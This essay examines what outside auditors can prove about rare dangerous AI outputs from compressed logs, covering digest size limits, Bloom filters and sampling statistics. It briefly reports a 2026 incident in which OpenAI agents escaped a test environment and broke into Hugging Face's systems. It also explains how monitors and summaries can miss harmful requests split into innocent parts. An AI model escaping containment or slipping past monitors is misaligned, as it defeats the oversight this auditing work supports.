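# What auditors can certify about rare AI behaviour from compressed logs

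## The auditor, the log and the claim

In an AI audit, someone outside a company examines the company's claims about its AI systems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare this to auditing company accounts. In both, the auditor sees material that the public cannot see and publishes a conclusion that the public can rely on. Much of this work concerns what a model can do, which auditors assess by giving the model test questions and scoring its answers.

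A different problem arises once the public starts using the model. A popular system answers an enormous number of requests, and a few of its replies may be harmful, such as a workable recipe for a nerve agent or code that breaks into a hospital's network. A regulator, an insurer or a customer may want to know whether this has happened. The evidence is in the company's logs, which are too long to read and which the company is usually reluctant to share. Auditors therefore tend to receive a compressed version, and have to work out what they can conclude from it.

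The *provider* is the company that runs the model and holds its logs. The *auditor* is an outside party that must reach a verdict on a claim without relying on the provider's word.

### What a log contains

The *full log* is the complete stored record of inputs, outputs and tool calls over a stated period. A tool call is an instruction from the model to other software, for example to search the web or send an email. For a chat service, an entry might hold little more than the user's text, the reply, the time, the account and the model version. Entries for agents (programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps) hold more. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two sample entries for an agent that summarises a firm's documents and emails them out. Each entry lists a reference number, the agent's name and version, the user's account, the tool, the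 recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment and the time. Neither entry records what the user understood or intended, which according to the paper can't be determined even from a complete log.

Suppose a service handles one billion interactions a month. An interaction is one request, the model's reply and any tool calls in between, and it takes up about 4 kilobytes, or some 700 words. The full log is therefore 4 terabytes. Suppose also that 1,000 of the interactions, or one in a million, may be dangerous. Those 1,000 take up only about 4 megabytes, and nobody knows beforehand which interactions are dangerous or whether any are.

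Somebody also has to define "dangerous." A *check* is a fixed rule or classifier that labels each interaction dangerous or not. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly dangerous interactions that it flags, and a *false alarm* is a harmless interaction that it flags. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, a check flags 900 of the 1,000 dangerous interactions and misses 100. If it also flags one harmless interaction in a thousand, it raises nearly a million false alarms, which somebody has to sort through to find the 900. Human readers also miss some dangerous interactions and flag some harmless ones. "Truly dangerous" needs a standard too, in practice probably the considered judgment of specialists, who will disagree about borderline cases.

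Certifying interactions one at a time also leaves their combinations uncertified, so an auditor can miss a dangerous request that a user has split into ten parts that each look innocent. Brundage and colleagues make the general point that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole: a model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still enable harm when other software chains its answers together.

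### Why the auditor receives less than the full log

Four terabytes fit on a single hard disk, so the log is easy to copy. But a person who spends three minutes on each interaction and reads for 2,000 hours a year would need 25,000 years to finish the month's log. A classifier can process the whole log, but then the auditor has to know which classifier ran and on what data. One tool for this is a *trusted execution environment*, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran.

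Providers' most public objection is users' privacy. A copyright suit by the *New York Times* and other news organisations against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, involved a dispute over how many conversations the plaintiffs' side could see. The plaintiffs asked for 20 million, picked at random from December 2022 to November 2024 and stripped of identifying details. OpenAI's chief information security officer called the request an "invasion of user privacy", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI also distinguished the request from an earlier order against Anthropic, a rival developer, which covered single prompts with their outputs. It argued that whole conversations reveal more, just as eavesdropping on a full conversation reveals more than hearing five seconds of it.

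On 5 January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld the orders to produce the sample, as described in the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The magistrate judge had also rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself for conversations that involved the plaintiffs, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The difference matters for audits because a random sample lets the outsider do the searching, whereas under OpenAI's offer the plaintiffs would have had to trust the company's search.

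An auditor ordinarily cannot ask a judge to order access. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors get access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. When Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, they knew of no provider that had made its interaction data, or even privacy-preserving metadata about it, widely available. The datasets that existed came from users who had volunteered their conversations.

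Trade secrets are a separate obstacle. Reuel and colleagues point out that a log can expose the provider's business and, if another firm has built a product on the provider's model, may also reveal how that product works. The same concern limits outsiders even after a serious incident. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

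Some of the log may also no longer exist. Keeping less data limits what a company can leak, but also what an auditor can check. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company should not retain data for longer than it needs it. Some providers, however, are required by law to keep logs. Records can also be lost by accident. In Zhao and colleagues' teaching case, a storage migration wipes out an hour of a server's log, so an auditor cannot say whether one particular email broke the rules.

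### Four kinds of digest

A *digest* is any record much shorter than the full log that someone computes from it. There are four families.

The shortest readable kind of compressed log is a count. For the running example, it might be a single line: one billion interactions, 212 flagged by the provider's classifier, 9 confirmed by staff. OpenAI has published such counts for its internal use of coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that over five months the company's monitoring system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps), of which about 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert and none triggered an alert of the highest severity.

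A written summary describes the log's content in prose, for instance "most chemistry questions came from students, and a small group of users asked about pesticides". A person or a language model can write it. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-written summaries to inform auditors about material too sensitive to share directly.

A random sample is a set of complete interactions picked by chance. An auditor's staff could read a sample of 10,000 from the billion, for example. The 20 million ChatGPT logs in the copyright suit are a much larger sample. Munene's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that the magistrate judge still considered them a small sample beside "tens of billions" of records. They amount to roughly one record in a thousand, or fewer.

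A cryptographic fingerprint has no readable content. A hash function produces it by turning a file of any length into a short value, often 32 bytes, that changes if anyone alters a single letter of the file. The provider could publish the fingerprint of September's 4-terabyte log on 1 October, and an auditor who later received the log could recompute the value and check whether the two match. Engineers often chain entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before it, which makes later edits detectable. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a prototype that gathers events from a model's fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring into a tamper-evident ledger of this kind. A *commitment* is a short cryptographic value that fixes data without revealing it, so that later changes are detectable.

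### Five claims that sound alike

Let N be the number of interactions in the period, K the number that are truly dangerous, and F the number that a given check flags. In the running example, N is one billion and K may be 1,000. The last column of the table gives the status of each claim if K is 1,000.

| Claim | Wording | In symbols | If K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | A dangerous output occurred | K ≥ 1 | True |
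| Absence | No dangerous output occurred | K = 0 | False |
| Rate | Fewer than one interaction in 100,000 was dangerous | K/N < 0.00001 | True |
| Check result | The provider's classifier flagged nothing | F = 0 | Depends on the classifier |
| Forecast | The model will not produce a dangerous output in future | Concerns interactions outside N | Open |

A provider whose model had written 1,000 nerve-agent recipes in September could truthfully publish the rate claim. If its classifier were poor enough, it could also truthfully publish the check result. Many readers would take either statement to mean that nothing had happened.

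One authentic example proves that a dangerous output exists, whatever the state of the other records. The auditor must establish that the model produced the output within the period and that the output is dangerous under the agreed rule. Zhao and colleagues apply the same logic to a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". They first make the claim testable by specifying one version of one policy, the emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and the three records that would settle it. A single email to a press address then contradicts the claim if the server that issues approvals has none for it. This requires the server's record of approvals to be complete, because the violation is a missing approval. A dangerous text doesn't require a complete record, because the text itself is the evidence.

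K = 0 is a claim about every one of the billion interactions. If an auditor has read 999,999,000 of them with perfect judgment and found nothing, any dangerous ones could still be among the remaining 1,000. Zhao and colleagues define their verdicts to reflect this difference between refuting a claim about all of an agent's actions and establishing it. They call such a claim *contradicted* when the records establish one violation. They call it *supported* only when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action conformed. In every other case the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

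The rate claim allows exceptions, which makes it weaker but much easier to work with. At the threshold in the table, it stays true for any K below 10,000. Whether that is good enough depends on the harm, since a rate of one in 100,000 is tolerable for most purposes if the harm is a rude reply, but not if it is a usable weapon design.

Providers can most easily make claims about a check's result. For example, OpenAI's figures on its coding agents show that its monitor rated no real conversation at the highest severity. This describes the monitor's output, and how much it implies about the agents depends on the monitor's sensitivity. OpenAI offered some evidence of that sensitivity: the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately through internal channels. This comparison is useful, but it covers only behaviour that an employee noticed, so it leaves out anything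 that both the employees and the monitor missed.

Any forecast from a log assumes that next month will resemble this one, which no log can show. Users change their habits, and Brundage and colleagues list what else can change while the underlying model stays the same, including the provider's standing instructions, the filters on inputs and outputs, the tools the model may use and the safety classifier around it. They estimate that an audit's conclusion may be misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state how long it is valid.

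### What the evidence has to answer

A *certificate* is a verdict with a stated claim, scope, error probability and list of assumptions. In the running example, it might state that fewer than one interaction in 100,000 with this service in September was dangerous under version 2 of the agreed rule. It would also state that the audit procedure wrongly approves a worse month at most 5 percent of the time, assuming that the log is complete and that the auditor's readers recognise every dangerous interaction they see. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on how organisations document their decisions, would add an explicit statement of what the record does not establish. That statement might disappoint the certificate's readers, but it is one way to reduce the gap Brundage and colleagues describe between what the public believes audits guarantee and the more limited job that auditors do.

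To issue a certificate from a digest, an auditor has to answer three questions. First, does the digest hold enough information to tell a month in which the claim is true from one in which it is false? A line that reads "0 flagged" could come from a month with no dangerous interactions or from a month with 1,000 that the classifier missed. Second, did the auditor look at enough of the log? A sample of 10,000 interactions from a log of one billion leaves 999,990,000 unread, and the auditor needs a basis for any conclusion about those. Third, can the auditor trust the record to be complete? If the provider has already removed entries from the log, even an enormous, honestly drawn sample represents only the entries that remain.

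Integrity and completeness are easily confused. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered the entries since the system wrote them, and *completeness* means that the log contains everything in scope that happened. Financial auditors have long distinguished completeness from *occurrence*, which means that the recorded events took place. Zhao and colleagues take this distinction from the international auditing standard ISA 315. Existence claims need occurrence, because a forged entry proves nothing, while absence claims need completeness.

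In the email case, the agent's log is signed and chained, and it passes cryptographic verification. It lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, a separate machine that all outgoing mail must pass through, shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account, and the signatures are valid in all three cases.

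## Mathematical limits on what a short digest can hold

Even if the log is complete and an honest provider computes the digest exactly as agreed, the digest may have too few bits for the auditor to settle a claim. Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how much one party has to tell another before they can work out an answer together, so we can use it to study how many bits a claim needs.

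The basic argument uses two possible logs. One contains nothing dangerous, and the other is identical except that the model gives out a nerve-agent recipe in a single interaction. If the agreed procedure turns both into the same digest, the auditor has the same evidence and must give the same verdict in both cases, which is wrong for one of them. Choosing the verdict at random doesn't solve this. An auditor who approves this digest with probability q wrongly approves the unsafe log with probability q and wrongly rejects the safe one with probability 1 − q, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more.

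A digest of b bits has only 2^b possible values, and there are many more possible logs than that, so some logs must share a digest. This is a problem only when those logs require different answers to the auditor's question. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give a small example. One AI agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the warehouse delivered. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 percent whichever type it sees, and their reports are the same whether the delivery was right or wrong. In a larger version with several product attributes, a Bayesian formula for combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a language model that received the underlying specifications got all 60 right. In the same way, a provider that reduces each interaction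 to a risk score may lose the evidence of a dangerous request split into innocent-looking parts.

### Rare events are cheap to record

A short digest can easily record whether a rare event occurred if the parties fix the check beforehand. The provider runs the check on all one billion interactions and writes down a 1 if it flagged anything and a 0 if it didn't. That single bit settles the claim F = 0. Recording the exact number of flagged interactions takes 30 bits, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion.

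Even a list of which interactions the check flagged is short. Suppose it flagged 1,000. The number of ways to choose 1,000 positions from N = 1,000,000,000 is

N × (N − 1) × … × (N − 999) / 1000!

The numerator is almost exactly N^1000. Its base-2 logarithm is 1,000 × 29.897, or about 29,897 bits, which is the number of bits needed to write down the positions one after another. The order of the positions doesn't matter, so dividing by 1000! removes log₂(1000!), or about 8,529 bits. That leaves roughly 21,400 bits, or 2.7 kilobytes. No method can use fewer bits for every possible list, because each list needs its own digest. Numbering all the lists and sending the right number reaches this limit. *ChainedFilter* (2023) gives a general formula for storing sets that matches this result to within a few bits.

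The list is shorter when flagged interactions are rare. If the check flagged half of all interactions, in no particular pattern, the list would need a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. For a check that raises a million false alarms, the list needs only about 1.4 megabytes.

Whatever the check misses is missing from all these digests as well, and a longer digest of its results wouldn't cure that.

### Questions that arrive after the digest

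Auditors don't always know in advance what they will need to check. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, describes organisations that need to test stored records against a new rule after an incident or a change of policy. They might need to check, for example, whether any agent emailed an address that the user never mentioned.

Suppose the auditor may later ask any of k yes/no questions about a log, and every pattern of answers is possible. There are 2^k patterns. If two logs with different patterns had the same digest, the auditor would get at least one question wrong for one of them. So the digest needs 2^k different values, which takes k bits. For a thousand questions that is only 125 bytes, so an auditor who can foresee a thousand questions should list them all in advance. The difficulty is with questions that nobody foresaw. If the auditor may ask about any detail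 of the text, the answers together determine the whole log, and the digest can't be shorter than the log after lossless compression, the kind a zip file uses.

The auditor might ask only one question, though, and accept an occasional wrong answer. Computer scientists call this case INDEX. Alice holds a string of n bits, and Bob holds a position i between 1 and n, which Alice doesn't know. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then state the bit at position i. Alice represents the provider writing the digest, and Bob represents the auditor who asks a question later.

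Alice can do little better than send the whole string. Roughgarden (2015), in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, proves that her message must grow in proportion to n for any fixed error probability below one half. He credits the result to Kremer, Nisan and Ron's 1999 paper, and *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) also credits a 1996 paper.

The proof counts the strings that Bob can answer well. Each message from Alice fixes his answers to all n possible questions, and those answers form a string. If her message is 0.1n bits long, there are at most 2^(0.1n) messages and so at most that many answer strings. At most about n × 2^(0.861n) strings differ from any one answer string in fewer than a quarter of the positions. For n of 300 or more, less than half of the 2^n strings that Alice might hold are therefore this close to at least one answer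 string. On the remaining strings Bob is wrong about at least a quarter of the positions, so his overall error is at least one in eight when string and position are random. Randomising the messages doesn't lower this bound, because a randomised method is a mixture of fixed methods, and the bound applies to each of them.

Suppose each bit records one unpredictable yes/no fact about one interaction in the running example. A digest that lets the auditor pick any interaction later and learn its fact without error needs a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. If the facts are the bits of the text, n is 32 trillion and the digest is as long as the log. Real text is repetitive, so lossless compression would shrink it considerably, and the bound applies to the unpredictable part that remains. The bound also covers a monitor that reads the traffic once as it passes and keeps only a small memory. Roughgarden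 and *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* both explain that the contents of this memory are the only message passed from the earlier traffic to the processing of later traffic.

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) applies this mathematics to AI records. An agent that works on a long task accumulates more text than its model can take in at once, so the software replaces the text with a summary. The paper proves that the shortest summary that answers a given set of later questions, at a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message in the corresponding problem with Alice and Bob. The paper is about an agent's working memory, but an auditor is in the same position whenever someone writes the summary before the auditor asks the question. A better model can't get below the minimum, because the proof makes no assumption about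 who writes or reads the summary. The proof does assume that whoever picks the question hasn't seen the summary.

The INDEX bound does not depend on an unproven conjecture, whereas many limits on computing time do. *Unconditional Boolean Dynamic Lower Bounds from Disjointness* (Ko, 2026) describes how researchers refuted two such conjectures in 2026, which removed the basis for some of those limits.

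The limit no longer applies if Bob can send the first message. He sends his position, which takes 30 bits for a billion interactions, and Alice replies with one bit. Chu and Shen measured the difference with language models. One agent held a manual with 16 or 64 yes/no entries, another held an error code, and their messages could total at most 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When the second agent sent its code first, the pair answered all 100 cases correctly, compared with 74 when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the code. Sending the error code first gave no advantage when software encoded the entire manual compactly enough to fit within 64 tokens.

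Even when the digest had enough bits, the model reading it could not always use them. With 1,024 entries and a limit of 256 tokens, the packed manual fitted, but the model got 3 of 25 cases wrong until the researchers allowed it more reasoning.

If an auditor asks first, the provider still has the full log and computes the answer from it. The auditor then needs some reason to believe that answer.

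### A watch-list that only the auditor knows

A regulator may want to know whether any account it is investigating appears in the log, without showing the provider its list of accounts. This is the set disjointness problem, in which two parties each hold a set of items and must decide whether the sets have an item in common.

Speaking first reduced INDEX to 31 bits, but conversation doesn't bring a similar saving here, at least when the sets are large. Let m be the number of items that could appear in either set. In *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems*, Sağlam and Tardos (2013) recount that Babai and colleagues first showed that the parties must exchange at least on the order of √m bits. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger then raised this to a constant fraction of m, and Razborov simplified their proof. The bound holds even if the parties use random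 choices, tolerate errors and send messages back and forth as often as they like. With a billion possible account numbers, the exchange therefore takes some fixed fraction of a billion bits.

As a rough intuition, Bob asks about a single position in INDEX, which he can state in 30 bits, but here he asks about an entire list. Describing a long list takes about as many bits as describing Alice's set.

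Short lists take fewer bits. If each set has at most k items, Sağlam and Tardos give the number of bits needed as about k × log₂(2m/k) without randomness, and on the order of k × log k for one randomised message. Suppose the provider's flagged texts and the auditor's watch-list each have 1,000 entries. The provider can send a 27-bit hash of each text, 27,000 bits in all. A million pairs could match by accident, each with a probability of one in 134 million, so the risk of a false match is below 1 percent.

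If the two parties can send messages back and forth, the number of bits they need falls to a constant multiple of k. Håstad and Wigderson found the method, which *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) also describes. The parties share a random sequence of subsets of all possible items. Alice announces the position of the first subset that contains all her items. Each subset contains her k items with probability 2^−k, so the position takes about k bits to state. Bob discards any of his items that lie outside the subset, which removes about half of them if the sets have nothing in common. He then announces the first subset that contains all his remaining items, Alice discards any of hers that lie outside it, and they continue taking turns. If a party runs out of items, the sets certainly don't overlap, because neither party ever discards a shared item. If the lists stop shrinking, the parties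 conclude that there is an overlap, with a small chance of being wrong. An auditor would prefer this kind of error, since the method never reports "no overlap" when there is one.

These methods save bits but weren't designed for secrecy, and each subset that Bob announces narrows down what could be on his list. They also need both sets to be small. The provider can meet that condition if a fixed check has already cut the log down to a short list of flagged interactions, but not if the auditor wants to search all one billion interactions.

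### Searching for an exact text

A Bloom filter lets an auditor test a watch-list privately against a digest of the entire log. The provider starts with a long row of bits, all set to 0. For each text in the log, it applies several hash functions, each of which picks one bit, and sets those bits to 1. To look for a text, the auditor applies the same hash functions and checks the bits they pick. If any bit is 0, the text is not in the log, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the text is probably in the log, though other texts may have set them.

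If a Bloom filter covers the complete log, a "no" proves that the item is absent, while a "yes" can be wrong. This is a rare case in which a digest supports a claim of absence even though nobody had specified the question when the provider wrote the digest.

The minimum size of such a digest follows from another counting argument. Let ε be the false-alarm rate, n the number of stored texts and u the much larger number of possible texts. The digest gives a "yes" for the n stored texts and for about εu others. Someone who has the digest therefore has to pick the n stored texts from about εu candidates instead of from u. This shrinks the choice by a factor of 1/ε, or log₂(1/ε) bits, for each text. The digest must supply those bits, so it needs at least n × log₂(1/ε) bits in total. Dietzfelbinger and Pagh (2008), in *Succinct Data Structures for Retrieval and Approximate Membership*, attribute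 this bound to Carter and colleagues and give the Bloom filter's size as 1.44 times the minimum. They also describe designs that come arbitrarily close to the minimum.

For a billion replies and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a digest needs at least 6.6 billion bits, or 0.83 gigabytes, and a Bloom filter takes about 1.2 gigabytes. A watch-list of 1,000 texts needs a stricter filter, since at 1 percent the auditor should expect ten false alarms from a clean log. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that the error rate per text must shrink in proportion to the length of the list. To keep the chance of any false alarm on the whole list near 1 percent, the rate per text has to be 0.001 percent, and the Bloom filter grows to 3 gigabytes.

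Letting a digest miss some stored texts, so that a "no" is no longer certain, saves little space. Guo and Li (2026) derive the minimum size for this case in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. By their formula, a digest that misses 10 percent of stored texts, with a 1 percent false alarm rate, needs at least 5.5 bits per text, compared with 6.6 if it misses none.

A Bloom filter matches only exact text. If the model wrote the recipe with one comma moved, the hash functions would map it to different positions, and the filter would correctly report that the auditor's version is absent. The provider could catch partial copies by storing every run of eight words instead. At about 700 words per interaction, the filter would hold up to 700 billion items and take up about 840 gigabytes, a fifth of the size of the log, and it would still miss paraphrases.

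Researchers have built filters that detect near matches, meaning strings that differ in only a few bits. *Distance Sensitive Bloom Filters Without False Negatives* (2016) proves that such a filter needs about as much space as the stored strings if it must make no errors. Two recipes for the same poison, one in English and one in Spanish, differ in far more than a few bits, so the auditor would have to test every possible wording, and there is no list of them.

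A written summary keeps more of the meaning, but it can lose the individual items completely. Tirmazi and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. The instructions specified that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits and described the kinds of address, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Canadian hockey. In each of three runs, the researchers then asked about 200 addresses, half of them from the list. The model was wrong 50 to 56 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size would be wrong on about a third of such questions, and the best possible digest of that size would be wrong on about a quarter, by the paper's formula. When the model could see the full list, it was wrong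 on 2 percent. The experiment covered only one service and one task, but the task was favourable because the instructions specified the type of question in advance.

### Digests that drop rare events by design

Some widely used methods of shortening data discard rare items first. One is an algorithm by Misra and Gries for finding the most common items in a long stream. It keeps a fixed number of counters, say 1,000. When an item arrives that already has a counter, that counter goes up by one. A new item takes a free counter if there is one. Otherwise it gets no counter, and all 1,000 counters go down by one. Any counter that reaches zero becomes free again.

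Each such reduction cancels 1,001 occurrences, one from every counter plus the new arrival. A stream of a billion items therefore allows at most 1,000,000,000 / 1,001 reductions, or about 999,000, and no item's count can be too low by more than that. This is good accuracy for an item that occurs 50 million times, but an item that occurs 999,000 times may be missing from the digest entirely. Suppose 1,001 topics appear in rotation, 999,000 times each. In every round the first 1,000 topics fill the counters and the last one empties them, so all counters end at zero. If one of the topics is nerve agents, the digest contains no sign of it. The 1,000 dangerous interactions in the running example are far too few for the method to guarantee any record of them.

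Roughgarden shows that any method that reads a stream once and estimates the count of its most common item to within 20 percent needs memory proportional to the length of the stream or the number of possible items, whichever is smaller. The proof turns set disjointness into a stream. Alice feeds in the items in her set, then Bob feeds in his, and some item occurs twice exactly when the sets overlap. The hard cases are therefore streams in which no item occurs more than twice. The difficulty comes from not knowing beforehand which item to count. A counter set aside in advance for nerve agents would need only 30 bits.

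Compression that aims for a low average error can drop rare events too. Suppose each interaction is dangerous with probability p, independently of the others, and the digest must let the auditor reconstruct the label of every interaction, with at most a share D of the labels wrong. The minimum number of bits per interaction is

R(D) = h(p) − h(D) for D below p, and R(D) = 0 for D of p or more,

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) and p is at most one half. This is a standard result of rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, and appears in Cover and Thomas's textbook *Elements of Information Theory*.

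In the running example, p is one in a million. With no errors allowed, the formula gives about 21,400 bits for the billion labels, which matches the count of lists. It gives 18,900 bits if 100 labels may be wrong, 10,200 if 500 may be wrong, and zero if 1,000 may be wrong. In the last case, the auditor needs no digest and can assume that every interaction was harmless, which is correct for 99.9999 percent of them but misses every dangerous one. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise a summary as 99.9999 percent accurate even if it contained no information about danger.

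The remedy is to limit misses and false alarms separately, as a Bloom filter does. The choice of error measure affects which kind of error a digest makes. Guo and Li study logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily and is standard in training language models. They find that when the stored facts are a tiny share of all plausible ones, the best short memory assigns high confidence to every true fact and also to some false ones. An auditor with access to the full log could look up these false alarms and dismiss them, but would have no entry to look up for a missed interaction.

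### Sizes for the running example

The table assumes one billion interactions, an honest provider and a complete log.

| Claim or question | Digest | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did a check fixed in advance flag anything? | One yes/no bit | 1 |
| How many interactions did it flag? | A count | 30 |
| Did each of 1,000 checks fixed in advance flag anything? | One bit per check | 1,000 |
| Which 1,000 interactions did it flag? | A list of positions | About 21,400 (2.7 kilobytes) |
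| Do 1,000 flagged texts overlap with a watch-list of 1,000? | A 27-bit hash of each flagged text | 27,000, with under 1 percent risk of a false match |
| Which topics occurred more than a million times? | 1,000 Misra-Gries counters | About 60,000, if a topic label takes 30 bits |
| Is one yes/no fact true of an interaction that the auditor picks later? | One bit per interaction | 1 billion (125 megabytes) if the facts are unpredictable |
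| Do two large sets of account numbers overlap, out of a billion possible numbers? | Any exchange of messages | A fixed fraction of 1 billion |
| Did the model output this exact text? | Bloom filter, 1 percent false alarms | 9.6 billion (1.2 gigabytes) |
| Did it output any of 1,000 exact texts? | Bloom filter, 1 percent false alarms over the whole list | 24 billion (3 gigabytes) |
| Is each label right, with one error in a million allowed? | None | 0, and all 1,000 dangerous interactions may be missing |
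| Any question about the text, named later | The log after lossless compression | Up to 32 trillion (4 terabytes) |

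## What random samples can prove about rare events

A random sample contains complete interactions, so the auditor can reread them to investigate questions that nobody foresaw. The auditor must still infer what the unread part of the log contains. How much they can conclude depends on the size of the sample, the quality of the readers and whether the claim is about past or future behaviour. The auditor also needs proof that the sample came from the true log, and cryptographic fingerprints can help provide it.

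### A sample with nothing in it

Suppose a share p of all interactions is dangerous and the auditor reads n of them, each picked independently at random. A single pick is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants to rule out every p at which a clean sample would happen no more than 5 percent of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

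If a random sample of size n contains no instances of the behaviour, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which a sample would be clean 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

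If a random sample of 10,000 interactions contains no dangerous ones, it shows that fewer than 3 in 10,000 were dangerous. A month of one billion interactions could still include nearly 300,000 dangerous ones. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes a sample of about 300,000 with none dangerous, and ruling out one in a million takes about 3 million. At three minutes each, reading 3 million interactions would take one person 75 working years, and the result holds only if that person misses no dangerous ones.

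The 95 percent means that the procedure wrongly passes at most one in twenty of the months whose rate is at or above the limit. The probability that this particular month was bad also depends on how likely that was beforehand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the number of tests from those prior odds and from how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs 9,204 clean tests for a harm rate of one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. These numbers are about twice what the formula above gives for a 1 percent error. They match a comparison in which the "safe" model also causes harm, at half the unsafe model's rate.

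None of this works if the provider publishes only the score. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a score of 0 percent, without the number of trials or the rounding rule, doesn't even show that no events occurred in the trials.

An audit can also fail when the rate claim is true. In the running example, the rate is in fact below one in 100,000, but 300,000 random reads still have a 26 percent chance of including at least one dangerous interaction, which fails the audit. A plan that allows one such find needs about 474,000 reads to keep the risk of passing a false claim at 5 percent, and it would pass this month 92 percent of the time. The auditor has to choose between the two plans before sampling, because switching to the more tolerant one after a find would give a month when the claim is false two chances to pass.

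### One dangerous interaction in a finite log

Suppose an auditor randomly samples n interactions from a fixed log of N, without reading any twice. If only one interaction in the log is dangerous, the sample contains it with probability n/N. To certify with 95 percent confidence that no dangerous output occurred, the auditor must have a 95 percent chance of catching even that single interaction, and so must read 95 percent of the log.

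If a log of N interactions contains K dangerous ones, a random sample of n interactions misses all of them with probability close to (1 − n/N)^K. For a log of one billion interactions and a given K, setting this probability to 0.05 gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous interaction.

| Clean sample rules out | Reads needed | Work for one person |
|---|---|---|
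| 1 or more dangerous interactions | 950 million | 23,750 years |
| 10 or more | 259 million | 6,500 years |
| 100 or more | 29.5 million | 740 years |
| 1,000 or more | 3 million | 75 years |
| 10,000 or more | 300,000 | 7.5 years |

The sample size needed to show that a behaviour is rare hardly depends on the length of the log. A random sample of 300,000 entries with no instances of the behaviour excludes a rate of one in 100,000, whether the log has a billion entries or a trillion. Showing that the behaviour never occurs takes work proportional to the length of the log.

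The required sample size also depends on whether the auditor samples single interactions or whole accounts. Suppose all 1,000 dangerous interactions come from one of the service's 10 million accounts. A sample of 3 million single interactions still has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But an auditor looking for requests that a user has split into innocent parts has to read whole accounts. Only one of the 10 million accounts is dangerous, so a 95 percent chance of catching it requires reading 9.5 million accounts.

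### Readers who miss things

Let s be the readers' sensitivity. The probability that a random pick is dangerous and that readers recognise it is s × p, which replaces p in the derivation. The bound becomes 3/(sn), and excluding a rate p takes 3/(sp) reads. For a rate of one in a million, a sensitivity of 80 percent raises the required sample from 3 million to 3.75 million, and a sensitivity of 50 percent raises it to 6 million.

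Claims about rates therefore require more reading, and a claim that the log contains no dangerous interactions may be impossible to support. Readers who go through the entire log find a single dangerous interaction with probability s. If s is 90 percent, reading all billion interactions once can't support "none" at 95 percent confidence, because the readers would miss a single dangerous interaction 10 percent of the time. A second complete reading by other people would raise the probability of finding it to 99 percent if the two groups made independent mistakes, but people with similar training probably overlook similar things.

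The auditor also has to estimate s, the readers' sensitivity. If the readers recognise all m of m test cases, the derivation above shows that their sensitivity is at least 0.05^(1/m), at 95 percent confidence. Establishing a sensitivity of 95 percent takes 59 cases without a miss, and establishing 99 percent takes 299. The estimates of sensitivity and of the event rate could each be wrong, so the auditor divides the permitted 5 percent error between them. At 2.5 percent each, the test set for 95 percent sensitivity grows from 59 to 72 cases, and the sample for a rate of one in a million grows to 3.9 million.

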